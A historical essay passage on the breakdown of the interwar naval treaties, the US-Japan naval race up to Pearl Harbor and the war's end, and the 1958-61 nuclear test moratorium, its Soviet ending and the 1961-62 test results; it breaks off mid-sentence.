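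In March, Hull told the embassy in London that he wished to invoke the clause and be free to choose the size of American battleships, but conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan was exceeding 35,000 tons (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938). France could not establish this with certainty either. Britain and the United States invoked the clause anyway at the start of April. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that France would not follow unless another European power broke the limit. Japan had already been building *Yamato* for five months, but Japanese naval circles quoted in the same report said that Japan would now have to build bigger ships if others did.

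In the U.S. State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*, the three powers raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, the size of the American Iowa class. The clause had worked in that it let the compliant states respond less than eight months after Japan began building *Yamato*, without proof that would have satisfied a court. But the rumours they were responding to understated the ship's size by some 18,000 tons, and the new limit was below its actual size by about the same amount. More accurate information might not have changed much, since the United States did not start building the first Iowa until June 1940.

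### The balance from 1936 to 1945

The United States had begun to make up its shortfall before Japan gave notice. Roosevelt ordered nearly a quarter of a billion dollars' worth of naval construction soon after taking office in 1933. The following year, the U.S. Naval Institute notes, Congress approved more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft over eight years. Three further acts followed. They authorised these tonnages of warships:

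| | March 1934 | May 1938 | June 1940 | July 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | – | 105,000 | – | 385,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 15,000 | 40,000 | 79,500 | 200,000 |
| Cruisers | – | 68,754 | 66,500 | 420,000 |
| Destroyers | 99,200 | 38,000 | – | 250,000 |
| Submarines | 35,530 | 13,658 | 21,000 | 70,000 |
| Total | 149,730 | 265,412 | 167,000 | 1,325,000 |

The 1934 act mostly replaced old ships and kept the navy within the treaty limits. The 1938 act, which Congress passed six weeks after the government invoked the escalator clause, allowed the fleet to grow by about a fifth. The two acts of 1940, which Congress passed as Germany overran France, nearly doubled the authorised tonnage and account for more than three-quarters of the tonnage in the table. The end of the treaties made this expansion lawful, but Germany's victories did more to cause it than Japan's withdrawal did.

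Few of these ships were ready when war came to the Pacific. The next table combines the US Navy's count of ships in service on 7 December 1941, from ibiblio's *Naval Combatant Strength, Atlantic Ocean, December 7, 1941*, with Zimm's count of surface warships under construction on 1 December. (Ibiblio is an online archive.)

| | US in service, Pacific and Asia | US in service, Atlantic | Japan in service | US building | Japan building |
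|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 9 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Aircraft carriers | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Heavy cruisers | 13 | 5 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Light cruisers | 11 | 8 | 17 | 22 | 4 |
| Destroyers | 67 | 92 | 103 | 43 | 9 |
| Submarines | 53 | 58 | 74 | not counted | not counted |
| Total surface warships building | | | | 82 | 21 |

Across both oceans, the United States had more battleships, destroyers and submarines than Japan, but it had to keep part of its fleet facing Germany. In the Pacific, Japan led in every category and had three times as many carriers. Britain and the Netherlands also had ships there, but they did not make up the difference in carriers. The American figures exclude two new battleships and a carrier that were still on trials, and the Atlantic carriers include a small escort carrier.

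Pearl Harbor altered the balance in battleships less than people often suppose. Zimm counts 17 American battleships in commission before the attack, including two still on trials. The Japanese sank five, two of which never returned to service, and damaged three others. By the second half of 1942 the United States could have sent 15 to sea, compared with Japan's 11.

The United States then won the building race. Between Pearl Harbor and Japan's surrender, it completed eight battleships, 17 large fleet carriers, nine light carriers and more than 300 destroyers. Japan completed *Yamato* and her sister *Musashi*, about ten fleet and light carriers (several converted from other ships) and a little over 60 destroyers. It turned a third Yamato hull into a carrier, which an American submarine sank ten days after completion, and abandoned the fourth. American carrier aircraft sank *Musashi* in October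 1944 and *Yamato* in April 1945.

### Why Japan went to war when it did

Japanese leaders foresaw the American naval buildup. ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, part of a history that former Japanese officers compiled after the war, gives the Japanese navy's forecasts. At the end of 1941 the navy put the ratio of American to Japanese ships at about 10:7, or 10:7.5 counting only ships fit for action. But the United States had more than 1.9 million tons under construction or planned, compared with less than 320,000 in Japan.

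The Japanese navy's existing plan would add 130,000 tons a year. Staff officers thought 200,000 would be difficult and 300,000 the most Japan could build with all its resources. They judged that the United States could build five or six times as much as Japan without much trouble. On the most optimistic view, Japan's strength would fall to about 50 per cent of America's in 1943 and to 30 per cent or less in 1944. The outlook for aircraft was worse. The navy expected to receive 8,000 planes in 1943, when American industry would produce 85,000 for all services.

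Japan's military leaders repeated this forecast when they argued for an early war. The naval chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told an imperial conference on 6 September 1941 that by the second half of 1942 Japan would find American preparations difficult to oppose. On 4 November he said that the navy had a good chance in the opening operations if war began in early December. The next day the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, told an imperial conference that Japan could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft.

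The forecast alone cannot explain the decision for war. Japan's leaders did not commit themselves to preparing for war with the United States until a year after the Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940, and many senior naval officers had shrunk from the idea until then. The new factor in the summer of 1941 was the loss of oil. Japan moved troops into southern Indochina in July, and the United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which cut off the oil. Japan had enough in stock for less than two years of war. *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* lists the shrinking stocks of oil and other materials first among the reasons against delay, ahead of American rearmament.

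Japan had enough oil to wait beyond December 1941, though not indefinitely. In late October, its leaders considered waiting until the following March. ibiblio's *Conclusions Reached After Study* gives their reasoning. They thought March would be better diplomatically, because Germany would be putting more pressure on the Soviet Union and Britain, but they rejected it on military grounds. They expected the balance of forces to shift against Japan, especially in the air, and the defences of Southeast Asia were growing quickly. Air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had risen by more than 10 per cent in two months, and 4,000 more soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya each month. By spring the Soviet Union might also be able to attack from the north.

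American rearmament therefore helped determine the month Japan chose to attack, though the changes Japan's leaders expected by March were mostly in aircraft and garrisons near their targets. The large American fleet due in 1943 gave them a reason to fight soon, but not to choose December over March.

Japan faced this choice because of its war in China. According to the October study, the talks with Washington were hopeless because the United States would not settle until Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. On 12 October, the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, met four of his ministers, and he and the foreign minister raised withdrawal as a possible solution. The army minister, Hideki Tojo, strongly opposed it, according to JACAR, Japan's digital archive of official records. Tojo became prime minister within a week. If Japan had agreed to leave China, it could probably have recovered its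 oil supply, and the growth of the American navy would not have forced it to choose between war and retreat.

Naval rearmament was one of several causes of Japan's decision to attack, and it mattered mainly because it made delay look dangerous to Japan. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes Maurer's judgement that the democracies rearmed too slowly, which gave Japanese planners an incentive to strike before Britain and the United States caught up. An earlier American programme might have deterred Japan, or it might have brought the dangerous period forward. The gap between what the United States had ordered and what it had in service made 1941 so dangerous. A state with more reserve capacity wins a long race, but until it turns that capacity into weapons, a weaker rival may have a reason to attack at once.

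### The historians' verdicts

Samuel Eliot Morison, a rear admiral who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, argued that the navy would have been better prepared for the war had the United States never signed the treaties. He said they left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and that Americans suffered terrible losses recovering them.

Morison's case holds only if the United States would have built the ships and bases that the treaties forbade. Andrade argues in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* that it would not have. He thinks that the mood of Congress and the public would probably have kept the navy from ever finishing its 1916 programme, and that without limits Japan would have built well over three battleships for every five American ones. He is just as sure that Congress would have refused money for bases in the western Pacific.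 Events after 1936 support him. The ban on fortifying Guam had lapsed, yet in 1939 the House of Representatives rejected a modest plan to improve the island's harbour. Morison is right that American forces were unready, but the treaties were not the main reason.

Japanese writers after the war, as summarised by the U.S. Naval Institute, believed that Japan had prospered and grown in relative strength while the limits lasted, and might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals and generals. Ruinous defeat gave these writers reason to think well of the years before it, but evidence from the time supports them. Costlow quotes Kato Tomosaburo, who had accepted the Washington ratio, as telling colleagues that Japan had "no chance" of completing its own battleship programme. Kato thought that Japan, as much the weaker country, would benefit from holding the Americans and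 British to a ratio of 10:10:6. The navy's 1941 forecasts showed that ratio shifting against Japan once the limits had ended.

The limits did hurt Japan politically, and Hall considers this more important than their effect on the fleet. In his account, they barely reduced the navy's operational strength after the first cuts in battleships, but they offended national pride, discredited the leaders who had accepted them and strengthened the faction that wanted to leave the treaties. The government therefore could no longer defend a ratio that suited Japan's interests.

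John Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation* (2008) argues, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary, that treaty limits and tight budgets together made American admirals more inventive. They rethought the design of battleships, carriers and submarines, and because they could not fortify island bases, they worked out how to cross the Pacific without them. Japanese admirals, preoccupied with ratios and a single decisive battle, spent too much on the Yamato class and neglected intelligence and defence against submarines. American submarines later devastated Japan's merchant shipping. The argument is persuasive on bases, where the treaty created a specific problem that the navy solved. It is harder to credit the treaties with the other innovations, since a navy short of money would have had to improvise anyway.

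In *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), Stephen Pelz dates the start of the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor to the failure of the London conference in 1936. That failure removed the ceilings on fleets, which would have prevented Japan from building the Yamato-class battleships and two new carriers. But Japan and the United States had both begun large programmes in 1934, and the American orders that most alarmed Japan came in 1940, because of Germany. If the treaties had survived 1936, they would probably have broken down by 1940, also because of Germany. Britain gave up the last of its naval limits when it went to war with Germany in September 1939.

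### Britain as a compliant state

Britain lost the most ground of the three main naval powers. It had the world's strongest fleet in 1922, but in December 1941 the US Navy counted four British capital ships in the Pacific, one of them under repair, against Japan's ten. Japanese aircraft sank two of the four, *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, within days. Britain had broadly kept to the treaties, so its decline looks like a warning to compliant states.

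Hall does not think the treaties caused Britain to fall behind the United States, because American industry had already overtaken British industry. A building race in the 1920s would have ended in American superiority at enormous cost to Britain, which also depended on the United States for trade and credit. By conceding parity, Britain probably delayed American superiority.

The treaties were more to blame for the state of British shipyards. The halt in battleship building left so few orders that some naval yards closed and others turned to merchant ships. Makers of guns and armour suffered most, and Vickers-Armstrong ended up as the only supplier. When Britain rearmed in earnest from 1935, two years after the United States, it was so short of capacity that it ordered armour plate from Czechoslovakia. Reserve capacity is what a compliant state most needs when a limit ends. The treaties were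 only part of the cause, because since 1919 the government had also told the armed forces to assume that Britain would fight no great war for ten years, and budgets would have been small in any case. Costlow cites a study which found that hopes of further naval agreements made it harder for the Admiralty to ask for carriers and aircraft, even within the limits.

Britain struggled in East Asia mainly because it had too many enemies. Hall points out that parity with the United States meant little for a country that had to protect an empire on every ocean. Britain completed its Singapore base in the late 1930s, but by then Germany and Italy threatened it at home and in the Mediterranean, and it could not spare a fleet to use the base. More battleships would have helped, but without the treaties Japan, France and Italy could also have built more, so Britain's relative position might not have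 been better. Britain lost some industrial capacity and several years of preparation because of the treaties, but they contributed little to its defeat in Southeast Asia.

### What Japan gained

When the limits lapsed, the United States led Japan in total tonnage by about 10 to 7. Japan's head start came from its preparations, which included an almost finished design for a giant battleship, a group of ships nearing completion, and cruisers ready to take larger guns. Cheating had added a little to that head start, but Japan could have made most of the preparations without breaking any rule.

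Five years after leaving the treaties, Japan still had about 70 to 75 per cent of American tonnage overall, by its own estimate. If the treaties had continued and both navies had built up to every limit, it would have had about 64 per cent, so leaving had gained Japan perhaps six to eleven percentage points. The gain was greatest in carriers, where the treaties had allowed Japan 60 per cent of American tonnage and it now had more ships than the United States. The five-year mark falls in the month when Japan's position was strongest, so these figures overstate what it gained by leaving. The Japanese navy itself forecast that the overall ratio would fall by at least half within three years. The idea of a crossing time fits this case poorly because the United States never fell behind in total tonnage. It started the war behind in carriers but caught up during 1943, after Japan had lost four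 of its best at Midway and as the carriers ordered in 1940 began to arrive in numbers.

The military and political result was a disaster for Japan. In the six months after Pearl Harbor, its local superiority at sea helped it conquer Southeast Asia and seize the oil it had gone to war for. By August 1945 it had lost those conquests, its navy and its empire. Leaving the treaties had freed the United States, which had far more industry, from the only agreement that limited how many warships it could build. That did not make Japan's defeat inevitable, since the war in China and the alliance with Germany did more to bring on the conflict.

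## How the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 ended

In 1961 the Soviet Union ended a halt in nuclear testing that it, the United States and Britain had observed for almost three years. It gave two days' notice, compared with the two years Japan had given before leaving the naval treaties. The Soviet Union broke a promise not to test first, though not a treaty, and it prepared a large series of tests while its diplomats were still discussing a permanent ban.

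### Why weapon designers wanted tests

In the 1950s, designers could not reliably calculate what a new warhead would do. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion in the first stage compresses and ignites the fusion fuel in the second, and computers were too weak to model this process well. Designers therefore learned from test explosions. William Ogle, a Los Alamos physicist who had helped to run the American tests, describes in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) how crews sampled the radioactive cloud, filmed the fireball and recorded how fast the chain reaction grew.

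Designers mainly wanted warheads with a better yield-to-weight ratio, meaning more explosive energy per pound. A lighter warhead lets a missile fly further or fit inside a submarine. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reviewed the subject for the White House. The panel, whose findings appear in the US State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, judged that the United States was close to the practical limit for heavy warheads but had "far to go" with light ones. It thought designers would probably have to test a light hydrogen warhead at about a quarter of its full yield. For a one-megaton weapon (a million tons of TNT), that means an explosion of 250 kilotons, about twelve times the size of the Nagasaki bomb.

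Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapons designer, thought his country could manage without nuclear tests. In 1958 he proposed dropping the rule that no device could enter service untested. Extracts from his memoirs, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), list his alternatives, which were to redesign devices so that they would not need testing, invest in computers, and find ways to study parts of a weapon without a full explosion. He was concerned about radioactive fallout, and calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill 10,000 people, according to sakharov.space, a website about his life. The Soviet government continued testing that autumn.

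### How the halt began

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was stopping its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series, and the Americans were about to start one. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, concludes that Moscow chose the moment to suit itself. President Eisenhower complained to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the timing and went ahead with the American series in the Pacific. He also had the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, enlarge the series in case he later decided to pause testing. The crews fired 35 devices instead of the planned 24 or 25.

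That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how a ban might be verified. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would begin. He would extend the halt year by year if the talks made progress. His deputy defence secretary thought a halt would be a military disadvantage, while his science adviser thought it would help the United States because it was ahead. Eisenhower based his decision largely on the political benefits.

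Both sides then tested as fast as they could. The Americans set off 37 explosions in Nevada in seven weeks, many of them small safety trials. According to Ogle, the last device was still hanging from a balloon when the deadline passed, because the weather had worsened. The general in charge cancelled the shot because the Geneva talks were due to open within hours. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower did not resume American testing in response, and the Soviet Union then stopped testing.

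The talks soon stalled over inspection. Seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In January 1959 they announced that the problem was worse than the Geneva scientists had thought. Burr and Montford note that this was partly a mistake, because the US Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. By the summer of 1960 the Western powers wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. The leaders might have struck a bargain at a summit, but it had collapsed by then because the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory.

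### What each government had promised

The moratorium consisted of separate public statements, each with its own conditions. In August 1958 Khrushchev agreed to talks but not to a halt in testing. Eisenhower's one-year suspension was due to end in October 1959, and he extended it to the end of December. He then announced that it would expire and that from 1 January 1960 the United States would consider itself "free" to resume testing, but would continue to refrain voluntarily and would give notice before any test. Burr and Montford read this as a compromise between officials who wanted to test and world opinion, which was strongly opposed to testing.

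The Soviet Union had made the firmer commitment. In August 1959 it promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did.

France, which had joined neither the halt nor the talks, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. Because France belonged to NATO, the Soviet Union could argue that France's allies would benefit from the test results. Ogle records that the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, first raised the matter at Geneva in March 1961, more than a year after the first French test. After the fourth test, he warned that further French tests might force the Soviet Union to resume testing.

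The Soviet Union withdrew from the moratorium in 1961 rather than violating it, because it announced that it was resuming tests and gave its reasons. It still broke its word, because the French tests were a poor excuse. France had never suspended testing, and if its first explosion released the Soviet Union from its promise, the Soviet government waited 18 months to say so. The charge of bad faith rests mostly on the secret Soviet preparations, but neither government had promised not to prepare. The United States was equally free to do so but did much less.

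### How American readiness declined

Eisenhower told the weapons laboratories to keep developing weapons with "no less urgency than in the past", and the Atomic Energy Commission told them to stay ready to test in case the Soviet Union resumed. The designers had plenty to do, starting with the data from 1958, but the organisation that staged tests in the field shrank because it had much less work.

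Ogle thinks the greatest single loss was a planning staff of about 60 military people, which disappeared in the summer of 1959. Between Pacific test series, this staff had combined every experimenter's requirements into one plan. In late 1959 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, ordered all test preparations to stop from 1 January 1960, the day the United States became free to test. The joint task force that had run the Pacific tests closed on 30 June 1961. By then the United States had largely dismantled its Pacific test site.

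The Nevada test site fared better, because research on rocket reactors, peaceful uses of nuclear explosions and the detection of underground tests kept contractors and safety crews at work there. By August 1961 it had eight or ten places suitable for a full-scale underground explosion, but most were tunnels, and Ogle thought weapon development needed vertical shafts.

The laboratories also ran very small nuclear experiments. In August 1958 Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore laboratory, had argued that any test too small to detect should be legal, and suggested a limit of at least 100 tons. General Alfred Starbird, the commission's head of weapons work, thought that would be politically unacceptable. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said that even a safety test would break the spirit of the moratorium if it produced any nuclear yield. In such a test, engineers set off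 a weapon's explosive at one point to check that an accident would not cause a nuclear blast. Los Alamos nevertheless fired about 35 "hydronuclear" experiments underground in 1960 and 1961. None released as much nuclear energy as a pound of high explosive, which was far too little to show that a new warhead worked. McDonnell writes that extremely low-yield tests during the moratorium at least violated its spirit, and by Bradbury's own standard they did.

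The two directors also disagreed about how ready the country needed to be. In January 1958 Bradbury told Starbird that a moratorium might do Los Alamos good, because the laboratory was so busy turning out weapons that it had no time to think. He said a new design took four years to get from test to stockpile, and asked, "What do a few months matter?" Teller believed the Soviet Union would cheat if it could, and wanted Livermore able to test at any time. In October 1958 Starbird warned that the Soviet Union would probably drag out the negotiations and cooperate just enough to keep the United States from testing.

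General Alvin Luedecke, who commanded the Pacific task force, recommended that the United States stay able to carry out three or four tests within three months and ten or twelve within nine. Ogle, his scientific deputy, opposed keeping a central planning organisation, arguing that people would be bored by the thankless work of revising plans that might never be used. In his history, he admits that he "could not see the broader points". Bradbury's reasoning that a few months mattered little also had a gap, because it held only if the rival had to start from scratch too.

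The commission quietly began preparing again in the spring of 1961. Starbird's successor, General Austin Betts, warned that news of the work might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. Officials charged some of the drilling and tunnelling to the earthquake-detection programme and kept the number of people involved small. Los Alamos had five devices ready and thought it could fire one roughly every two weeks, but it lacked suitable holes and cable. In July, reporters toured the Nevada site and wrote that work was advancing on two tunnel complexes. Even so, Betts told Livermore at the end of the month that his orders were to do nothing the press might notice.

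John Foster, who took over at Livermore and later wrote the foreword to Ogle's book, concluded that the Soviet Union could prepare elaborate tests in secret while the United States was "severely self-constrained". Foster had long argued for testing, but the commission's records support this conclusion.

### What the experts predicted

Bethe's panel reported four days before the Soviet announcement of March 1958. It expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of that year. If testing continued, the Soviet Union would probably improve faster because it had further to go, and both countries would eventually approach the same limits. This suggested that a halt would preserve the American lead.

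But the panel thought the lead might be worth less than it looked. The Soviet Union would probably already have warheads for most of its major needs, and its larger missiles could carry heavier ones. The United States needed light warheads, which required the most testing. Its laboratories might also decline during a halt, especially if their staff believed the halt was permanent. The members could not agree whether stopping would be a net military advantage or disadvantage. Burr and Montford stress the panel's finding that a ban would leave the United States with important technical advantages, but a country can stay ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if it had gone on testing.

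The panel also repeated a 1957 intelligence forecast that if the Soviet Union badly needed to test and ran a fairly high risk of being caught, it would probably denounce the moratorium openly and falsely blame the West. The US State Department's *Probable Soviet Position on Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1959) found no overriding Soviet need to test then, because the political gains from a halt were greater. It warned that this might change if a long time passed without a treaty and the armed forces came to need new weapons. It listed bombs above eight megatons among the designs the Soviet Union might want to test. The analysts were largely right about how and why the halt would end, but did not try to predict when.

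In the summer of 1961 President Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the United States needed to resume. The US State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* gives its forecasts for three situations:

| Situation | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither side tests | The United States keeps some technological superiority "for some time" |
| The Soviet Union tests secretly underground and the United States does not test | The Soviet Union could gain superiority after as little as three to four years of extensive testing |
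| Both sides resume | Both probably reach about the same level fairly soon |

The panel thought the Soviet Union had a strong incentive to test, especially if it wanted smaller, more mobile missiles. But it found no American test so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical, and it left the decision to political judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly criticized the report.

Early in August, Kennedy asked the panel members whether they would still want the United States to resume testing first if the Soviet Union was not testing secretly and American underground tests would lead it to resume testing in the atmosphere. Ogle reports that Foster said yes, while Panofsky and Bradbury said no. Bradbury feared that the Soviet Union could overtake a country that tested only underground.

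None of the three situations in the panel's summary matched what happened a few weeks later. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing with a full series ready, while the United States could carry out only a few underground tests at short notice. The panel had compared the two countries' warhead designs but not how soon each could start testing, and that difference in readiness gave the Soviet Union its head start.

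### The search for secret tests

Much of the American debate was about a different danger, that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret. Teller said publicly that it had been testing underground since the halt began. The Panofsky panel did not know whether it had, because some suspicious activity was as consistent with other kinds of work as with secret testing. Fisk, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy* (1961), explains why the evidence was so thin. The American monitoring network had at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting an underground explosion of more than five to ten kilotons in the Soviet Union, but it could not tell one from an earthquake.

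Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark, who headed theoretical work at Los Alamos, did not believe that the Soviet Union had tested. Mark added that explosions small enough to hide could not have changed the strategic balance much. Ogle also quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then on Kennedy's staff, who noticed that Livermore's scientists had once stressed how easily the Soviet Union could test in underground caverns, but by August 1961 insisted that underground tests would not be good enough for the United States.

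No evidence of secret Soviet tests has emerged since. According to the foreword to Ogle's history, neither country tested between the end of the 1958 series and September 1961. Russia's official list of Soviet tests, published in 1996, has none in that period and dates the first Soviet underground test to October 1961. Such a list would not include experiments as small as the American ones. The Soviet Union gained its head start by preparing for tests, and seismographs could not detect those preparations.

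### Khrushchev's decision

The best evidence for when the Soviet Union decided to resume testing comes from Sakharov. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Khrushchev announced the decision in July 1961 at a specially convened meeting in the Kremlin. Sakharov was the only person there to object openly, arguing that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security. An extract from his memoirs in Time's *Sakharov* dates his objection to 10 July.

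Sixteen days later Khrushchev met John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. According to the Soviet minutes, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive), Khrushchev said that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb, and that he had told them the Americans might test first "and thereby help us". In the American account that Ogle cites, Khrushchev also claimed to have put off a decision so far, which was untrue if Sakharov's date is right.

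The start of the practical work is harder to date, because the records of July 1961 date only the decision. According to the foreword to Ogle's history, the Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in the 65 days from 1 September, with "every evidence of careful and deliberate preparation". Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, went further and wrote that the Soviet Union had obviously been preparing throughout the Geneva negotiations. That is an inference from the size of the series, but it is reasonable in part. The first explosion came less than eight weeks after the Kremlin meeting, which is very little time to build devices, prepare the test ranges and assemble crews from nothing. The Soviet Union had probably kept its test organisation in much better order than the United States had, and may have started specific preparations before July.

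Khrushchev decided to resume testing during a crisis over Berlin. He was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would put Western access to the city in doubt, and both sides were strengthening their forces. On 13 August East Germany began to close the border between East and West Berlin. Kennedy, meanwhile, was moving slowly towards resuming American tests. According to Burr and Montford, he decided in late July to prepare for tests "not earlier than 1962" and to try diplomacy again first. In August he approved preparations for underground tests but would not commit to carrying them out.

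On 28 August, Kennedy's negotiator, Arthur Dean, returned to Geneva with new proposals, which the Soviet delegation rejected at once. The same day, the Soviet Union warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. Moscow radio announced on 30 August that Soviet testing would resume. The Soviet government blamed the Western military build-up and the French tests, much as the American analysts had predicted. It also said it was an "open secret" that the United States was on the threshold of underground testing and was waiting for a pretext. The claim was half true, since the Americans were preparing to test but had not decided to do so. When the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, raised concerns a week later, Khrushchev again defended the tests as a response to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council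 of Ministers* (1961).

Sorensen recalled that Kennedy's first reaction was unprintable. He was angry with the Soviet leaders for deceiving him and with himself for believing them. The first Soviet test took place on 1 September, while the Geneva conference was still in session.

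## What the nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 gained for each side

The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons from 1 September to 4 November 1961, while the United States could respond with only a few underground explosions. Two years later, the Soviet Union was ahead in the heaviest warheads, but the United States kept a clear lead in the light ones it most wanted for its missiles.

### Counting the Soviet tests

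American monitors detected 44 Soviet tests in the autumn of 1961. The NSAM 205 Committee (1963), which assessed Soviet testing under a presidential order, National Security Action Memorandum 205, counted 24 below 100 kilotons, six between 100 kilotons and a megaton, and 14 above a megaton. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, now lists 59 for 1961. The Americans probably missed mostly very small explosions, because even in 1963 their network could not reliably detect an atmospheric test of less than five kilotons over the Soviet Union. For the second Soviet series, from August to December 1962, the Americans counted 66 tests and the website lists 79.

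The Americans undercounted the tests but overestimated some of the yields. In early October 1962 the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), the panel under Hans Bethe that analysed Soviet tests, put the total yield of that year's series so far at 130 megatons. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) uses Russian publications to reconstruct the tests at the Arctic site, where the Soviet Union exploded almost all its largest bombs. It gives about 133 megatons for the whole of 1962, although more than 30 tests were still to come when the panel made its estimate. For 1961 it lists 24 atmospheric explosions at the site with a total yield of 86 megatons, whereas some Western estimates from the 1980s had put that autumn's total at 200.

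Soviet designers built the largest bomb, which weighed 26 tons, to test a 100-megaton design at about half its full yield. A bomber dropped it on 30 October 1961, destroying every building in a settlement 55 kilometres away and breaking windows 900 kilometres away. American analysts estimated its yield at 58 megatons, and early Russian publications gave the same figure. Khalturin and colleagues prefer this to the official Russian figure of 50. The difference is within the error of 20 to 30 per cent that American intelligence allowed for large explosions.

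Many of the other tests trained the armed forces or checked weapons already in service. A submarine fired two nuclear torpedoes in October, and crews launched missiles with live warheads. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, noted that several aircraft had taken part in many of the bomb drops, apparently to give their crews practice.

### What the fallout revealed

American aircraft collected debris from the Soviet explosions, and chemists analysed it for signs of how each device had worked. Analysts estimated each device's yield from seismic and other signals, then combined it with the debris results to estimate the device's weight. For explosions below 100 kilotons the yield estimate could be wrong by 40 to 100 per cent. The analysts tended to credit the Soviet Union with the greatest capability that the data allowed.

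Bethe's panel, the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, included John Foster of Livermore, who had wanted to resume testing, and Carson Mark of Los Alamos, who had doubted that small secret tests could matter much. It met three times before reporting in January 1962. The panel found "a highly sophisticated nuclear weapons technology" and was most impressed by the work on weapons between 1.5 and 5 megatons. Of the twelve tests in that range, three appeared to be proof tests of devices from 1958, and a fourth closely resembled another 1958 device. At least two more were modest but significant improvements on older designs, and three were very different from earlier devices. The Soviet Union therefore appears to have used at least a third of these tests to confirm weapons it had designed before the moratorium.

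The panel found less Soviet progress in light weapons. It identified only four tests between about 0.3 and 0.85 megatons and concluded that the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American technology at low weights. It also found that the small fission tests had given the Soviet Union a range of improved weapons, some probably for the battlefield.

Time's *The Atom* gave a more alarming account, reporting that the Soviet Union had made "giant strides" and could now produce just about any warhead in the American arsenal. The panel's finding on light weapons contradicts the second claim. According to Time, Kennedy asked the gloomy meeting that discussed the early results, "Just what did you gentlemen expect after all of the Soviet shots?"

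The Soviet tests of 1962 brought further progress, but officials thought much of it had little military value. The panel's report of February 1963, attached to the *Memorandum from Gould to the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense* (1963), noted considerable progress in weapons with yields between 400 and 1,200 kilotons. Soviet designers were paying more attention to intermediate yields, though still less than the Americans were. The NSAM 205 Committee reviewed these findings and concluded that the advances below a megaton were "not of major significance" for Soviet military capabilities. It also saw no radical advance in the two large bombs, of about 6 and 26 megatons, tested in December 1962.

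In August the NSAM 205 Committee (1963) reached a similar verdict on the small fission weapons. It found one new family of light weapons, with yields from about 2 to 15 kilotons, flexible and useful. But eight of the 35 small explosions in the 1962 series involved designs that hardly seemed worth developing, and five appeared to be mostly failed hydrogen bombs. These verdicts covered weapons of small and intermediate yield and two large tests, but not the main Soviet advance, which was in heavier weapons.

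### Kennedy's decision to test in the atmosphere

On 3 September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that would not require inspection. Two days later, after further Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered underground tests to begin. Khrushchev rejected the proposal on 9 September.

The first American test, Antler, took place in a Nevada tunnel on 15 September. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Nuclear Test Summary* (1963) lists only five American tests before the Soviet series ended and ten by the end of the year, one of which was an experiment in peaceful uses. Atmospheric tests took much longer to arrange because the United States had let its Pacific test organisation close. It also needed a new site, since its old ones at Eniwetok and Bikini were too near inhabited islands. Britain offered Christmas Island in the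 central Pacific.

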